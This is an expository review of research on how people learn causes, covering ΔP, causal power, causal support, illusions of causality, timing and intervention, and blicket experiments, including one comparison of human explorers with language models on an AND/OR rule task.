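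People can also use causal power to predict a cause's effect in a new setting, if the power stays the same there. Ichien and Cheng use the term causal invariance for the assumption that a cause operates the same way where people apply their knowledge as where they acquired it. They argue that without this assumption, people could not even aim at causal beliefs that generalize. For example, the cause that raised the rate from 80% to 90% has a power of 0.5. In a place where the rate without the cause is 10%, the cause will raise it to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 55% if its power stays the same, but only to 20% if its ΔP does. Where the rate without the cause is already 95%, a constant ΔP would imply an impossible rate of 105%.

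That shows that ΔP can't be constant everywhere, but it doesn't show that causal power is constant. A dropped cigarette is much more likely to start a fire in a dry forest than in a wet one. Cheng treats combinations like that of cigarette and dryness as causes in their own right, but a person who has seen only dry forests can't tell that dryness matters.

### Does either formula match people's ratings?

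Buehner and Cheng (1997), in *Causal Induction*, compared possible causes that had the same ΔP but different rates of the effect without the cause. *From Covariation to Causation* (Buehner, Cheng and Clifford, 2003) later reported the study in full. In one experiment, participants saw 16 cases for each of 15 combinations of rates, such as an effect in 8 of 8 cases with the cause and 6 of 8 without it. For the same positive ΔP, ratings tended to be higher when the effect was more common without the cause. Causal power, unlike ΔP, predicts this trend.

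But people also gave different ratings to combinations with the same causal power. In 2000, the psychologists Lober and Shanks tested one set of four combinations in which the effect occurred in all 28 cases with the cause, and in 21, 14, 7 or 0 of the 28 cases without it. Causal power is 1 in all four, but ΔP rises from 0.25 to 1, and the ratings rose with ΔP.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, reanalyzed both sets of data. The table shows how closely each measure correlates with the average ratings, after an adjustment for how people use the scale. The last row is their own measure, causal support.

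| | Buehner and Cheng | Lober and Shanks |
|---|---|---|
| ΔP | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Causal power | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Causal support | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Some ratings contradict both of the older measures. When the effect was equally common with and without the cause, both measures imply a rating of zero, except that causal power is undefined if the effect always occurred. But participants gave higher ratings the more common the effect was. And in one set of ratings from Lober and Shanks, where ΔP was always 0.4, participants rated a rise from 12 to 24 cases in 30 lower than a rise from 0 to 12 or from 18 to 30. ΔP implies equal ratings here, and causal power implies higher ratings the more common the effect was without the cause.

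### Evidence that a link exists

Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that ΔP and causal power both measure how strong a link is, assuming that there is one, while people are often judging whether there is a link at all. Causal support compares two graphs. In one, only the background affects the effect, and in the other, the cause does too:

support = log [P(data | link) / P(data | no link)]

Each probability is an average over all possible strengths of the causes, with every strength from 0 to 1 assumed equally likely before the data are seen. Suppose one patient takes a new drug and recovers. If there is no link between the drug and recovery, the average chance of recovery is the average background rate, 1/2. If there is a link, the patient stays ill only when background causes and the drug both fail to produce recovery. The average chance of that is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the average chance of recovery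 is 3/4. The ratio of 3/4 to 1/2 is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.41, which is weak evidence for the link. ΔP and causal power are undefined here because there are no untreated patients.

The measure also explains the ratings when ΔP is zero. Suppose researchers inject eight mice with a chemical and leave eight alone, to see whether it activates a gene. If the gene is active in none of the sixteen mice, the chemical has failed in all eight injected mice, and the odds of a link fall to a ninth of what they were. If the gene is active in all sixteen, the chemical could not have increased the number of injected mice with an active gene, and the odds rise only by a factor of about 1.4. It is therefore sensible to be confident that there is no link in the first case and unsure in the second.

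The dip in the middle has a similar explanation. Chance variation is greatest for rates near 50%, so it could more easily produce a difference between 12 and 24 cases in 30 than one between 0 and 12. Griffiths and Tenenbaum looked for the dip with 108 students, who rated imaginary experiments on mice. The dip appeared when ΔP was 0.40 or 0.07. When ΔP was 0.02, causal support implied that ratings would rise with the base rate, but participants gave higher ratings to 2 against 0 mice in a hundred than to 51 against 49. Chi-squared, a statistical test of association, matched the ratings in this experiment slightly better than causal support did (a correlation of 0.965 against 0.952).

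In another experiment, 20 people sorted cards showing the results of different studies by how likely it was that the chemical had an effect. When half of the treated mice and none of the untreated ones responded, 17 of the 20 people ranked the larger studies higher. When no mice responded, 16 ranked the larger studies lower. ΔP and causal power don't depend on the size of a study, so they can't explain either ordering. In a third experiment, 20 people ordered five stages of evidence for a treatment: no patients, one recovery, three recoveries, twenty recoveries, and twenty recoveries alongside twenty untreated patients who stayed ill. Fifteen of them put the stages in exactly that order, which is the order causal support gives.

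In the sorting tasks, people judged how likely a link was, which is what causal support measures. White had earlier asked people for ratings and found no reliable effect of the total number of cases. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that ratings hide the effect because people can give two studies the same number. They also report that answers change considerably when people are asked how many of the mice without an active gene would have one after an injection, which is a question about causal power.

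So no single formula accounts for all the ratings, and a rating that differs from one of them is not necessarily a mistake. "How strongly does this chemical cause the gene to be active?" could refer to the difference the chemical makes to a group, its chance of working on a mouse whose gene would otherwise be inactive, or the evidence that it has any effect. Better wording probably wouldn't remove the ambiguity entirely. The 108 students used a scale that ended at "does cause the gene to be expressed every time", which sounds like a measure of strength, yet causal power matched their answers worst, with a correlation of 0.66.

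### Illusions of causality

People generally distinguish strong relationships from weak ones, but they often see a cause where there is none. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews 20 years of experiments on this error. In its example, 80 of 100 patients recover with a pill and 80 of 100 recover without it. The difference between the two recovery rates, ΔP, is zero, yet participants often judge that such a pill works. Researchers have since given the same task to language models.

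The illusion is stronger when the effect is frequent. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* describes a classic experiment in which Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked people how much control a button gave them over a green light. The button did nothing, but people thought they had more control when the light came on often. According to *Causal illusions in the classroom*, the same bias appeared when participants saw only one case a day for 24 days, so it does not require a rapid stream of events.

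The illusion is also stronger when the supposed cause is frequent. A frequent cause, like a frequent outcome, increases the number of coincidences, the A cases, to which people give extra weight. Outside the laboratory, people can often choose how frequent the cause is, and someone in pain has good reason to take a remedy at every opportunity. In one experiment that Matute and colleagues review, participants chose which patients would get a worthless drug. For some participants, the drug always had side effects. These participants gave it less often, saw more patients recover without it, and believed in it less.

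To test whether the illusion comes from wanting to be in control, the group let some participants give out the drug while others watched exactly the same series of patients. Both developed similar illusions. In a further experiment, limiting the supply of the drug mattered more than whether participants treated patients or just watched. In other studies, participants judged the relationship accurately after being told to test it by acting on about half of the occasions, as an experimenter would.

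A simulation of the Rescorla-Wagner rule produced the same pattern for a while. With cause and effect unrelated, the strength of the cause rose at first and took longest to fall when each occurred 80% of the time. The rule implies that the illusion disappears with enough experience. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodriguez-Ferreiro, 2019) tested this prediction in people, and the illusion weakened but did not disappear.

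Part of the measured illusion comes from the rating scale. If a scale runs from 0 ("no effect") to 100 ("definitely causes"), random answers average 50. When there is no effect, every wrong answer is too high, so errors can't cancel out. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, showed people a machine that gave electric shocks and had a light unrelated to them. Half used a one-sided scale from 0 to 100, and half used a two-sided scale from −100 ("definitely prevents") to 100.

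| How often light and shocks occurred | One-sided scale | Two-sided scale |
|---|---|---|
| Both 75% of the time | 57 | 39 |
| Both 50% of the time | 43 | 17 |

The illusion was smaller on the two-sided scale but did not disappear. Ng and colleagues also asked participants how many shocks they would expect in 100 cases with the light on and 100 with it off. When both events were frequent, the answers averaged 72 and 45, although the true rate was 75% whether the light was on or off. These participants had seen three times as many cases with the light on as with it off, and they underestimated the rate when it was off. When both events occurred half the time, the answers were 53 and 47, close to the true rate of 50%, but the causal ratings were still positive. So errors in learning the rates explain some of the illusion, and the rest arises when people turn the rates into a causal judgment.

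### Can the illusion be reasonable?

Causal support may partly justify answers above zero. Participants in the 50% condition saw 32 cases, eight of each kind. By Griffiths and Tenenbaum's formula, this evidence multiplies the odds that the light produces shocks by about 0.38. Someone who began with even odds should still think there is a 27% chance of a link, so an answer above zero on a one-sided scale is not absurd. On a two-sided scale, however, the chance that the light prevents shocks should cancel out the chance that it produces them, unless people have some reason to expect causes that produce effects rather than prevent them.

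Uncertainty also does not explain why frequent causes look more effective. People see a link more readily when 80 patients are treated and 20 are untreated than when the numbers are reversed, but the two comparisons are roughly as uncertain because precision depends about equally on both groups.

A better defense is that seeing two events occur together is strong evidence of a link when both are rare. Suppose a person expects a cause and an effect each to occur 10% of the time. If they are unrelated, they will occur together in 1% of cases. If they are related, so that the effect follows the cause half the time, they will occur together in 5%. Seeing them together once multiplies the odds of a link by five. A case in which neither occurs has a probability of 81% without a link and 85% with one, so seeing one barely changes the odds. Most things that people wonder about in daily life are probably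 rare, and giving extra weight to cases where both events occur would then be a good habit.

*Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* reports two experiments that support this defense. Participants who had learned to expect a frequent effect had a weaker illusion in the next task, and those who had learned to expect a rare effect had a stronger one. But expecting rare events becomes less reasonable as people see more cases. If we apply the weights from the 10% example to the 32 cases in the light experiment, the odds of a link rise by a factor of about 47. By then, participants had seen both events 16 times, which is strong evidence that neither was rare.

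The other common defense is that a false alarm can do less harm than a missed danger. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015), in *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, give the example of a person who mistakes a harmless branch for a snake and wastes some energy running away, whereas mistaking a snake for a branch could be fatal. They add that the advantage of erring on the side of false alarms can shrink or reverse in other circumstances. A sick person who relies on a worthless remedy may go without one that works.

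The harm a mistake could do is also a better reason to act on a possibility than to believe it. If a bite is a thousand times as bad as running away, it makes sense to run whenever the chance of a snake is above about 0.1%, even if the object is almost certainly a branch. Acting on every slight chance makes false beliefs harder to correct. People who take a harmless but useless pill for every headache, just in case, never find out how quickly their headaches would have passed without it.

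## How people use timing and their own actions

In the rating experiments, participants knew which event was the possible cause and which was the effect. In everyday life, people often also have to work that out, for several variables at once. Even perfect statistics usually fit many causal graphs, and people's statistics are far from perfect. But people also know when each event happened and what they had just done themselves, which a table of frequencies leaves out.

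### Learning a graph from records

In *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003) gave people three tasks that involved distinguishing between competing causal graphs. Participants could do this to some degree from observation alone, and did substantially better when they could also intervene.

Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, show how badly observation can go. They asked 33 students to imagine testing a new rocket. The rocket followed a chain: high temperature caused high pressure 80% of the time, and high pressure caused a launch 80% of the time. Neither effect ever occurred without its cause. The students saw the results of 50 tests, one by one:

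| Temperature | Pressure | Launch | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | 16 |
| High | High | No | 4 |
| High | Low | No | 5 |
| Low | Low | No | 25 |

They then chose among five graphs, and by far the most popular was a common effect, in which temperature and pressure separately influence the launch. The records are inconsistent with this graph, because pressure was high in 20 of the 50 tests but in none of the 25 with low temperature. If temperature and pressure were independent, as this graph implies, the chance of that would be about three in a million.

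The display may have encouraged the mistake. It showed temperature and pressure together, and the students then clicked a button to see whether the rocket had launched. Events would unfold in the same order if the launch were a common effect of temperature and pressure.

The same students also did a version in which they could set one of the first two variables themselves. The correct chain was now the most popular answer, although their choices overall were not statistically distinguishable from chance. The students did become better at noticing that the launch is independent of the temperature once the pressure is known. Of the 33 students, 19 gave judgments that agreed with this, compared with 8 after observation.

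*The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) found that people infer causes better when they can act than when they only observe. One experiment supported the explanation that people treat their own action as the most likely cause of whatever changes next. The paper ruled out the explanation that acting helps by producing more informative data.

People learn causes from observation much better when causes never fail. Deverett and Kemp (2012), in *Learning Deterministic Causal Networks from Observational Data*, told 36 people about linked particle detectors. An active detector always activated every detector it pointed to, and particles were rare. Participants saw which detectors were active together and drew the links. For example, if A and B both point to C, the possible patterns are A with C, B with C, and C alone. If C points to both A and B, the patterns are all three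 together, A alone, and B alone. All 36 participants identified both of these graphs.

When a cause always produces its effect, a single case can rule out a causal link. If A is active and C isn't, A does not activate C. In the rocket example, a failed launch at high pressure doesn't rule out a link, because high pressure sometimes fails to cause a launch.

The participants also took coincidences into account. Suppose all three detectors are active on six occasions. A chain from A to B to C could produce this only if the particle hit A every time, which has a probability of 1 in 729 if each detector is equally likely to be hit. The participants preferred graphs in which any detector would set off the other two, and they became more confident as the pattern repeated.

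Participants also reliably found two five-variable graphs that most people in an earlier study had failed to find. But they had just solved 32 smaller problems, all the observations stayed on the screen, and Deverett and Kemp had described the rules clearly, so the absence of noise may not fully explain their success. People can evidently reason well about a system when they know it has no noise.

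### Order, delay and regularity

An effect can't precede its cause, so the order of events rules out some causal graphs. It can also favor one of the remaining graphs over another. Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Time in Causal Structure Learning*, describe a simple model that treats every order a graph allows as equally likely. A chain A → B → E allows only one order. If A instead causes B and E separately, three orders are possible, with B first, E first, or both together. Seeing A, then B, then E therefore triples the odds of the chain relative to this second graph, and seeing that order four times multiplies them by 81.

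People rely on the order of events even when it misleads them. In a 2006 experiment by Lagnado and Sloman, which Bramley and colleagues review, a virus spread through a computer network, and participants had to work out which computers were connected. They preferred graphs that matched the order in which the computers displayed the infection, even when the pattern of which computers became infected supported a different graph. Order and pattern can conflict if, for example, A infects B but B is quicker to display a warning. B's warning then comes first whenever both are infected, even though B is never infected unless A is, and A is sometimes infected without B.

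Trusting the order of events is usually sensible, because people tend to notice causes before their effects. But order can't distinguish a cause from an early sign, such as a barometer needle falling before a storm.

People also consider whether the length of a delay fits how they think the cause works. A short delay leaves less time for other causes to act, but people can favor a longer one when they expect the process to take time. *Active causal structure learning in continuous time* (Gong, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Buehner and McGregor in which a ball went into an apparatus and a light came on. Participants who knew that the ball had to roll to a switch gave higher causal ratings when the light took a few seconds to come on than when it came on at once. Rats also learn across long delays, avoiding a food that made them sick hours after they ate it.

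The regularity of delays can distinguish causal graphs that predict the same order of events. Suppose S always comes first, then A, then B, and in three runs A comes 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds after S. If B comes 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds after S, it follows A by exactly one second each time, which suggests a chain in which S causes A and A causes B. If B instead comes 2 seconds after S in every run, a chain would need delays from A to B of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds, which exactly offset the changes in A's timing. It is simpler to suppose that S causes B directly with a regular delay. Bramley and colleagues found that people could make accurate judgments from delays alone when the order of events was held constant.

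Systems built to compensate are an exception, as they are with faithfulness. Bramley and colleagues note that the chain could still be correct if someone had designed the second link to cancel variation in the first.

Causal beliefs can also change the order in which people think they saw events. Bechlivanidis and Lagnado's *Time Reordered* describes an earlier study of theirs in which participants learned a new causal relation from a computer puzzle game. What they learned could reverse their judgments of which event came first. So a person's memory of the order is not always independent evidence for a causal belief.

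### Why acting helps

A self-chosen action is usually independent of hidden causes, as is treatment assigned by coin toss in a drug trial. If someone flips an unfamiliar switch on a whim and a lamp comes on, a hidden common cause is unlikely to explain both events.

The advantage disappears when people act for a reason connected with the outcome. People who take a cold remedy when they feel worst, for example, tend to feel better afterwards even if the remedy does nothing.

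People can also act to create a situation that would rarely occur on its own. Lagnado and Sloman (2002) ask whether wine causes headaches directly or only by blurring the drinker's vision. A person could track their drinking and headaches over many evenings, or drink a lot of wine with both eyes closed. If no headache follows, wine probably causes headaches only by blurring vision.

But people who mix actions with observations have to remember which results came from their own actions. In the rocket experiment, pressure was never high at low temperature unless a student set it high. When students did set it high, the temperature was low about half the time. Lagnado and Sloman later asked them how likely high pressure was at low temperature. The average answer was not zero but close to the frequency the students had seen, which included the results of their own actions. The students may have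 failed to set those results aside. Or they may have thought the question was about how often the two had occurred together, in which case their answers were accurate.

### Acting in real time

Most experiments reset the system after every test. Gong and colleagues instead let 74 people interact with each device for 45 seconds without resetting it. The devices had three or four components, and participants could click up to six times to activate them. Each causal link worked 90% of the time, with an average delay of 1.5 seconds, and some devices contained loops.

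A click of this kind leaves the component's usual causes in place, so it is not quite do(x). For example, a component in a loop can come on again a few seconds later. In a second experiment, 95 participants could also block a component, which cuts the arrows into it while the block lasts.

In the first experiment, participants identified 67% of the links correctly in devices without loops and 51% in devices with them. Guessing would give 25%, and an ideal learner given the same events would have scored 93% and 98%. So participants had generated nearly all the evidence they needed but couldn't fully interpret it. Devices with loops produced almost four times as many events per second, which gave the ideal learner more information but gave people more to work out. In 5% of trials, Gong and colleagues could not calculate the ideal answer because there were over 10¹⁵ possible explanations of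 which events had triggered which.

People seemed to anticipate this difficulty. They waited an average of 9.4 seconds between clicks on devices with loops and 5.5 seconds on devices without them, and they tended to click when few further events were due. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power would have had much less reason to wait, but people often learn most from tests whose results they can follow.

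Being able to block components did not obviously make the task easier. Accuracy in the second experiment was 65% for devices without loops and 52% for devices with them. But that experiment also included more densely connected devices, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the first.

Participants' errors reflect their use of order. In the first experiment, 18% mistook a three-component common cause for a chain, linking its two effects in the order they happened to appear. Nobody mistook a three-component chain for a common cause, though 15% added a direct link from A to C in the chain A → B → C.

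### Direct and indirect effects

People often mistakenly infer a direct link from A to C when A affects C only indirectly, in experiments with and without timing information. Turning on A makes C come on, so the effect looks direct to a person who considers only A and C.

The best test for a direct link from A to C is to turn A on while holding B off. Suppose that each link works 80% of the time and that a component comes on by chance 10% of the time. If A affects C only through B, C comes on only by chance, with probability 0.1. If there is also a direct link, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82. The odds of a direct link therefore rise about eightfold if C comes on and fall to a fifth of what they were if it stays off. Turning A on and leaving B free is much less informative. If B and C both come on, the odds of a direct link rise by less than a fifth.

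Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, compare people's tests with those of an ideal learner, who always chooses the test expected to reduce uncertainty the most. The ideal learner starts by turning on one component at a time and later keeps others switched off to separate direct effects from indirect ones. In an experiment, 120 people also preferred to turn on a single component, but they changed their approach less as evidence accumulated. Turning on one component alone made up 57% of first tests and 50% of last ones.

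Participants were also more likely to turn on a component they already believed had effects (49% of the time, compared with 30% for other components). In an earlier study by Coenen and colleagues, people often did this even when the result could not distinguish between the two graphs they were considering, and they did it more often under time pressure. Turning on a suspected cause is a reasonable way to check whether it has any effect, but a poor way to find out whether it acts through another component.

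### Neurath's ship

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their theories to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one plank at a time while the rest keeps them afloat. Bramley and colleagues turn this comparison into a model of causal learning. An ideal learner assigns a probability to every possible graph. Their learner keeps just one graph and revises it link by link. After each test, the learner:

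1. adds the result to the recent evidence,
2. picks a pair of variables and reconsiders the link between them, taking the rest of the graph as given,
3. repeats this for a few pairs, then stops,
4. forgets the recent evidence if the graph has changed.

Suppose the true causal structure is the chain x → y → z, with links as strong as in the last example, and the learner has so far found only x → y. The learner turns on x, and both y and z come on.

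Suppose the learner first reconsiders the link between x and z. Without a link, z came on by chance, which has a probability of 0.1. With x → z, the probability of z coming on is 0.82. With z → x, it is 0.1 again, because the learner set x by hand, so an arrow into x makes no difference. The learner picks each option with a probability proportional to these numbers, so the chance of adding x → z is 0.82/1.02, or about 80%.

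The learner next considers y and z. The new arrow from x already explains why z came on, so the evidence does little to show whether y and z are linked. The chances are about 30% for no link and 35% for an arrow in each direction. Whichever the learner picks, the graph now wrongly includes a direct link from x to z.

If the learner had started with y and z, the chance of adding y → z would have been 79%, which gives the correct chain. If the learner then reconsidered x and z, there would be a 46% chance of leaving them unlinked. Otherwise the learner would add x → z, because an arrow from z to x would create a loop, which the model excludes. So two people with the same evidence can reach different graphs because they considered the pairs in a different order.

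This learner discards evidence but does not lose all of it, because the current graph reflects earlier results and small revisions preserve most of what the learner inferred from them. An early mistake can therefore persist long after the evidence for it is gone.

In the experiment with 120 people, participants had to redraw the whole graph after every test without seeing their previous answer, yet they changed few links each time. The table compares them with three simulated learners. One follows the ship model. Another keeps its graph until a surprising result, then picks a new one at random, weighting each graph by its probability given all the evidence. The third picks a new graph this way after every test.

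| Average number of links changed | Three variables | Four variables |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.92 | 1.69 |
| Ship model | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| New graph after a surprise | 0.73 | 1.64 |
| New graph after every test | 1.47 | 2.94 |

By these averages, the learner who waits for a surprise is closest to the participants. But Bramley and colleagues point out that this learner either changes nothing or makes large jumps, whereas people made larger changes less often. Inattentive answers also inflate the participants' averages, and participants who scored clearly above chance changed fewer links. The ship model came closest to people's final accuracy and fitted their judgments best overall.

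But individuals differed, and a cruder rule also described their judgments well. Under this rule, the learner draws an arrow from whatever they turned on to everything that came on, and removes the arrows to everything that didn't. A learner who follows it mistakes every indirect effect for a direct one. Participants did worst on chains, identifying about half of the links correctly, compared with almost 60% for common effects.

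### Acting, watching and proposing

The blicket task, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000, is a standard way to study this kind of learning, especially in children. The learner has to find out which objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. The machine may follow an OR rule, where any one blicket is enough, or an AND rule, where it takes several together. In earlier studies, preschoolers accepted an AND rule when the evidence supported it, while adults tended to assume an OR rule.

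The adults in those studies had only watched a fixed series of demonstrations. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether adults would do better if they could experiment. They recruited 306 adults and renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that nobody would recognize the task. There were four objects. Half of each group faced an AND rule and the other half an OR rule. Afterwards, participants identified the nexioms and then chose between descriptions of the two rules.

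The 102 explorers tested any combinations they liked and stopped when they were ready. Each of 102 observers watched the tests and results of one explorer. Another 102 people, the proposers, came up with tests of their own but saw the results of an explorer's tests instead. Under the AND rule, the groups scored as follows:

| | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
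| Explorers | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Observers | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Proposers | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Observers saw the same evidence as explorers, so the quality of the tests can't explain the gap between 0.69 and 0.45. A likely reason is that explorers' tests answered the questions they had in mind at the time, while an observer wondering about one object might be watching a test of another. Explorers may also have paid more attention.

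Thinking up tests did not help the proposers, and Samiei and colleagues conclude that learners need to see the results of the tests they choose. But the proposers did much worse than people who proposed nothing, which the lack of a benefit would not explain. Someone who knew there were two nexioms would guess the right pair 17% of the time. The proposers may have attached other people's results to their own tests and so learned false things. If so, their score measures the harm done by mismatched feedback and doesn't isolate the benefit of acting.

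More than two-thirds of the observers correctly chose the AND rule without testing anything. Adults in earlier studies may have failed partly because the demonstrations were short or ambiguous, and not only because they could only watch.

Even explorers found the AND rule harder. They ran 9.6 tests on average, compared with 6.4 under the OR rule, and 34 of 51 got both the objects and the rule right, compared with 48 of 51. Samiei and colleagues attribute this to the greater ambiguity of AND rules, but the ambiguity depends on which tests people choose. Under an OR rule with two nexioms, testing each of the four objects alone identifies both the nexioms and the rule. Under an AND rule, all four of those tests fail, but four tests are still enough if each leaves out a different object and uses the other three, because the machine stays off exactly when a nexiom is missing. Explorers typically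 began with single objects and gradually moved on to pairs, which suits the OR rule.

Samiei and colleagues gave the same task to six language models. Each model had 24 trials per rule, four for each possible pair of objects. The table shows how often explorers and models got both the objects and the rule right.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human explorers | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
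| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Every model did worse under the AND rule, as people did. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models fell short of the top human explorers there, but they defined those explorers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5, a 2025 model since overtaken by newer ones, did considerably better than the average human explorer. It was also no less efficient, averaging 10.4 tests in the AND trials it solved, compared with 11.2 for successful people.

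## How people draw on mechanisms, kinds of things and other people

The adults who tested the nexioms had almost no clues to start from, because no object looked more likely than another to switch on the machine. Outside the laboratory, people usually know more. A driver whose car won't start checks the battery and the fuel, not the color of the seats, because the driver has some idea of how cars work.

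### What people ask when they look for a cause

Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (1995), in *The role of covariation versus mechanism information in causal attribution*, asked people what they would need to know to explain an event, such as John's accident on Route 7 the day before. Traditional theories implied that people would ask about covariation, meaning how accidents vary with the driver, the place and the occasion. They would ask, for example, whether other people had accidents that night or whether there was something special about John. Participants usually asked other questions, such as whether John was drunk or the car had a mechanical problem. Johnson and Ahn (2017), in *Causal Mechanisms*, describe these questions as tests of possible mechanisms, the processes by which causes bring about their effects.

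An event explained by one mechanism can itself be the mechanism behind another event. For example, Mary crashed into a truck because talking on her phone distracted her and she missed a red light. The crash is also the mechanism by which her driving delayed traffic on the interstate.

Asking whether John was drunk still relies on covariation, because the question is worth asking only if drunk drivers crash more often than sober ones. Ahn and colleagues therefore ran a fourth experiment to test whether a mechanism adds anything to the frequencies it implies. One group read statements such as "John does not know how to drive" and rated how strong a covariation each implied. A second group then had to explain the accident. Some learned that John can't drive, and others learned the equivalent covariation, that John is much more likely to have an accident than other people. Those who learned the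 mechanism were much more willing to accept the suggested cause.

This preference makes sense by the standards of formal causal inference. John may have more accidents than other people because he drives for a living, at night or on bad roads, in which case another driver in his place would crash just as often. His accident rate alone doesn't rule out these confounders. Knowing that he drives badly gives a reason to expect an accident on any road.

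### Theories that generate causal graphs

Knowledge of mechanisms also helps people learn new causal relations. Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe this formally in their framework of theory-based causal induction. A theory, in their sense, specifies three things:

- what kinds of things exist and what can be true of them
- which of these can affect which, and how probable each link is
- what form the effects take, such as whether a cause always works and whether one cause is enough

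In the mouse experiments from the research on causal support, the kinds of things are chemicals, genes and mice. A researcher can inject a chemical into a mouse, and a gene can be active in a mouse. Each chemical affects each gene with probability p, and no other links are possible. The causes combine according to the noisy-OR equation, as in Cheng's theory of causal power.

With one chemical and one gene, this theory allows only two graphs, one with an arrow and one without. With two chemicals and two genes, there are four possible arrows and therefore 2⁴ = 16 graphs. Without the theory, four variables allow 543 loop-free graphs. The theory also supplies the prior probabilities. Each arrow is present independently with probability p, so a graph with three of the four arrows has a prior probability of p³(1 − p). Bayes' rule then updates these probabilities using the data.

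People seem to have such expectations. Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe a 1982 study by Thomas Shultz in which young children expected a lamp rather than a fan to produce a spot of light, and a fan rather than a tuning fork to blow out a candle. In a later study, adults heard that a yellow liquid raised animals' heart rates by 3 points and a blue one by 7, then predicted the effect of a mixture. Their predictions depended on whether they believed the liquids worked through their taste or strength.

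### Learning from two trials

With a strong enough theory, a learner needs very little data. Suppose that one block in six is a blicket, independently of the others, and that the machine comes on exactly when at least one blicket is on it. An experimenter puts blocks A and B on the machine together, and it comes on. The experimenter then tries A alone, and it comes on again. The probabilities change as follows:

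| Which blocks are blickets | At the start | After A and B together | After A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25/36 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 5/36 | 5/11 | 5/6 |
| Only B | 5/36 | 5/11 | 0 |
| Both | 1/36 | 1/11 | 1/6 |

Each trial eliminates the graphs that contradict it, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to sum to 1. After two trials, A is certainly a blicket. The probability for B rose from 1/6 to 6/11 after the first trial and fell back to 1/6 after the second, because A alone was enough to explain why the machine had come on. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce this fall, since it changes a cue's strength only when the cue is present, and B was not on the machine in the second trial.

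If five blocks in six are blickets, B has a 5/6 probability of being a blicket after the same two trials. So a learner's conclusion about B should depend entirely on how common blickets are.

In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues review a 2004 experiment that tested this with children. The children first saw 12 blocks from a box, of which either 2 or 10 activated the machine, and then saw the two trials with A and B. Nearly all of them called A a blicket in either case. Four-year-olds were likely to call B a blicket if blickets were common and unlikely to if they were rare. Three-year-olds did not seem to take the base rate into account.

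To get finer judgments, Griffiths and colleagues gave 60 students a cup of golf pencils, some of which supposedly contained "super lead", and a detector built from a disguised coffee maker. Five groups learned different base rates of super lead, from 1/6 to 5/6. By the end, all 60 students gave pencil A the highest rating, and their ratings of B had mostly returned to where they started. In the group with a base rate of 1/2, the ratings of B ended slightly lower. Some of these students may have reasoned that if half the pencils are special and A is one of them, B must be ordinary.

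The correlation between the Bayesian predictions and the average ratings was 0.97. But a simpler strategy could explain most of this result. Students might have deduced that A was special and then used the base rate for B because they had no clear evidence about it. So in a second experiment, 20 students never saw a pencil tested alone. They learned that two pencils in twelve were special, then saw the detector respond to A and B together, and then to A and C together.

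| | Probability by Bayes' rule | Average rating, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each pencil at the start | 17% | 2.5 |
| A and B after the first trial | 55% | 4.6 |
| A after both trials | 88% | 6.7 |
| B and C after both trials | 27% | 3.4 |

People can't deduce whether any one of these pencils is special, but their ratings followed the predicted order. The ratings were less extreme than the predictions. Even someone who started with a 25% probability that a pencil is special, as the first ratings suggest, should have reached 84% for A.

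Sixteen four-year-olds saw the same sequence with blocks, after learning that blickets were rare. They called A a blicket 87% of the time, B 63% and C 50%. They then saw the machine respond to two new blocks together and called each a blicket 87% of the time. Bayes' rule correctly predicts that children would be more doubtful about B and C than about the new blocks. But these percentages are very high, given that the experimenter had just told the children that most blocks in the box were not blickets. Griffiths and colleagues do not conclude that the children were calculating with Bayes' rule.

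### Reliable and unreliable machines

Learning this quickly also depends on assuming that blickets always turn the machine on. Suppose the machine comes on for A, stays off for B, and comes on twice for A and B together. B cannot be a blicket if that assumption holds, but if blickets sometimes fail, B might be one that failed once.

Griffiths and colleagues showed 24 adults either a reliable detector or one that sometimes failed to detect a special pencil. Everyone then saw the same kinds of test trials. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating of pencil B was 0.6 after the reliable detector and 3.75 after the unreliable one. Another 24 participants, all four-year-olds, did a version with blocks. Those who saw the reliable machine called block B a blicket 8% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw the unreliable one.

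The 79% probably doesn't come only from reasoning about reliability. In other trials, B was only tested alone, and it failed every time, either once or three times. Children called it a blicket about 15% of the time, and the type of machine made no significant difference. But if five blocks in six are blickets and the machine makes an error 10% of the time, the probability that B is a blicket is 36% after a single failure and only slightly higher, 40%, after the full sequence, because A already explains why the machine came on with both blocks on it. Adults rated the two cases similarly. Children seem to have thought B was more likely to be a blicket because it was on the machine when the machine came on.

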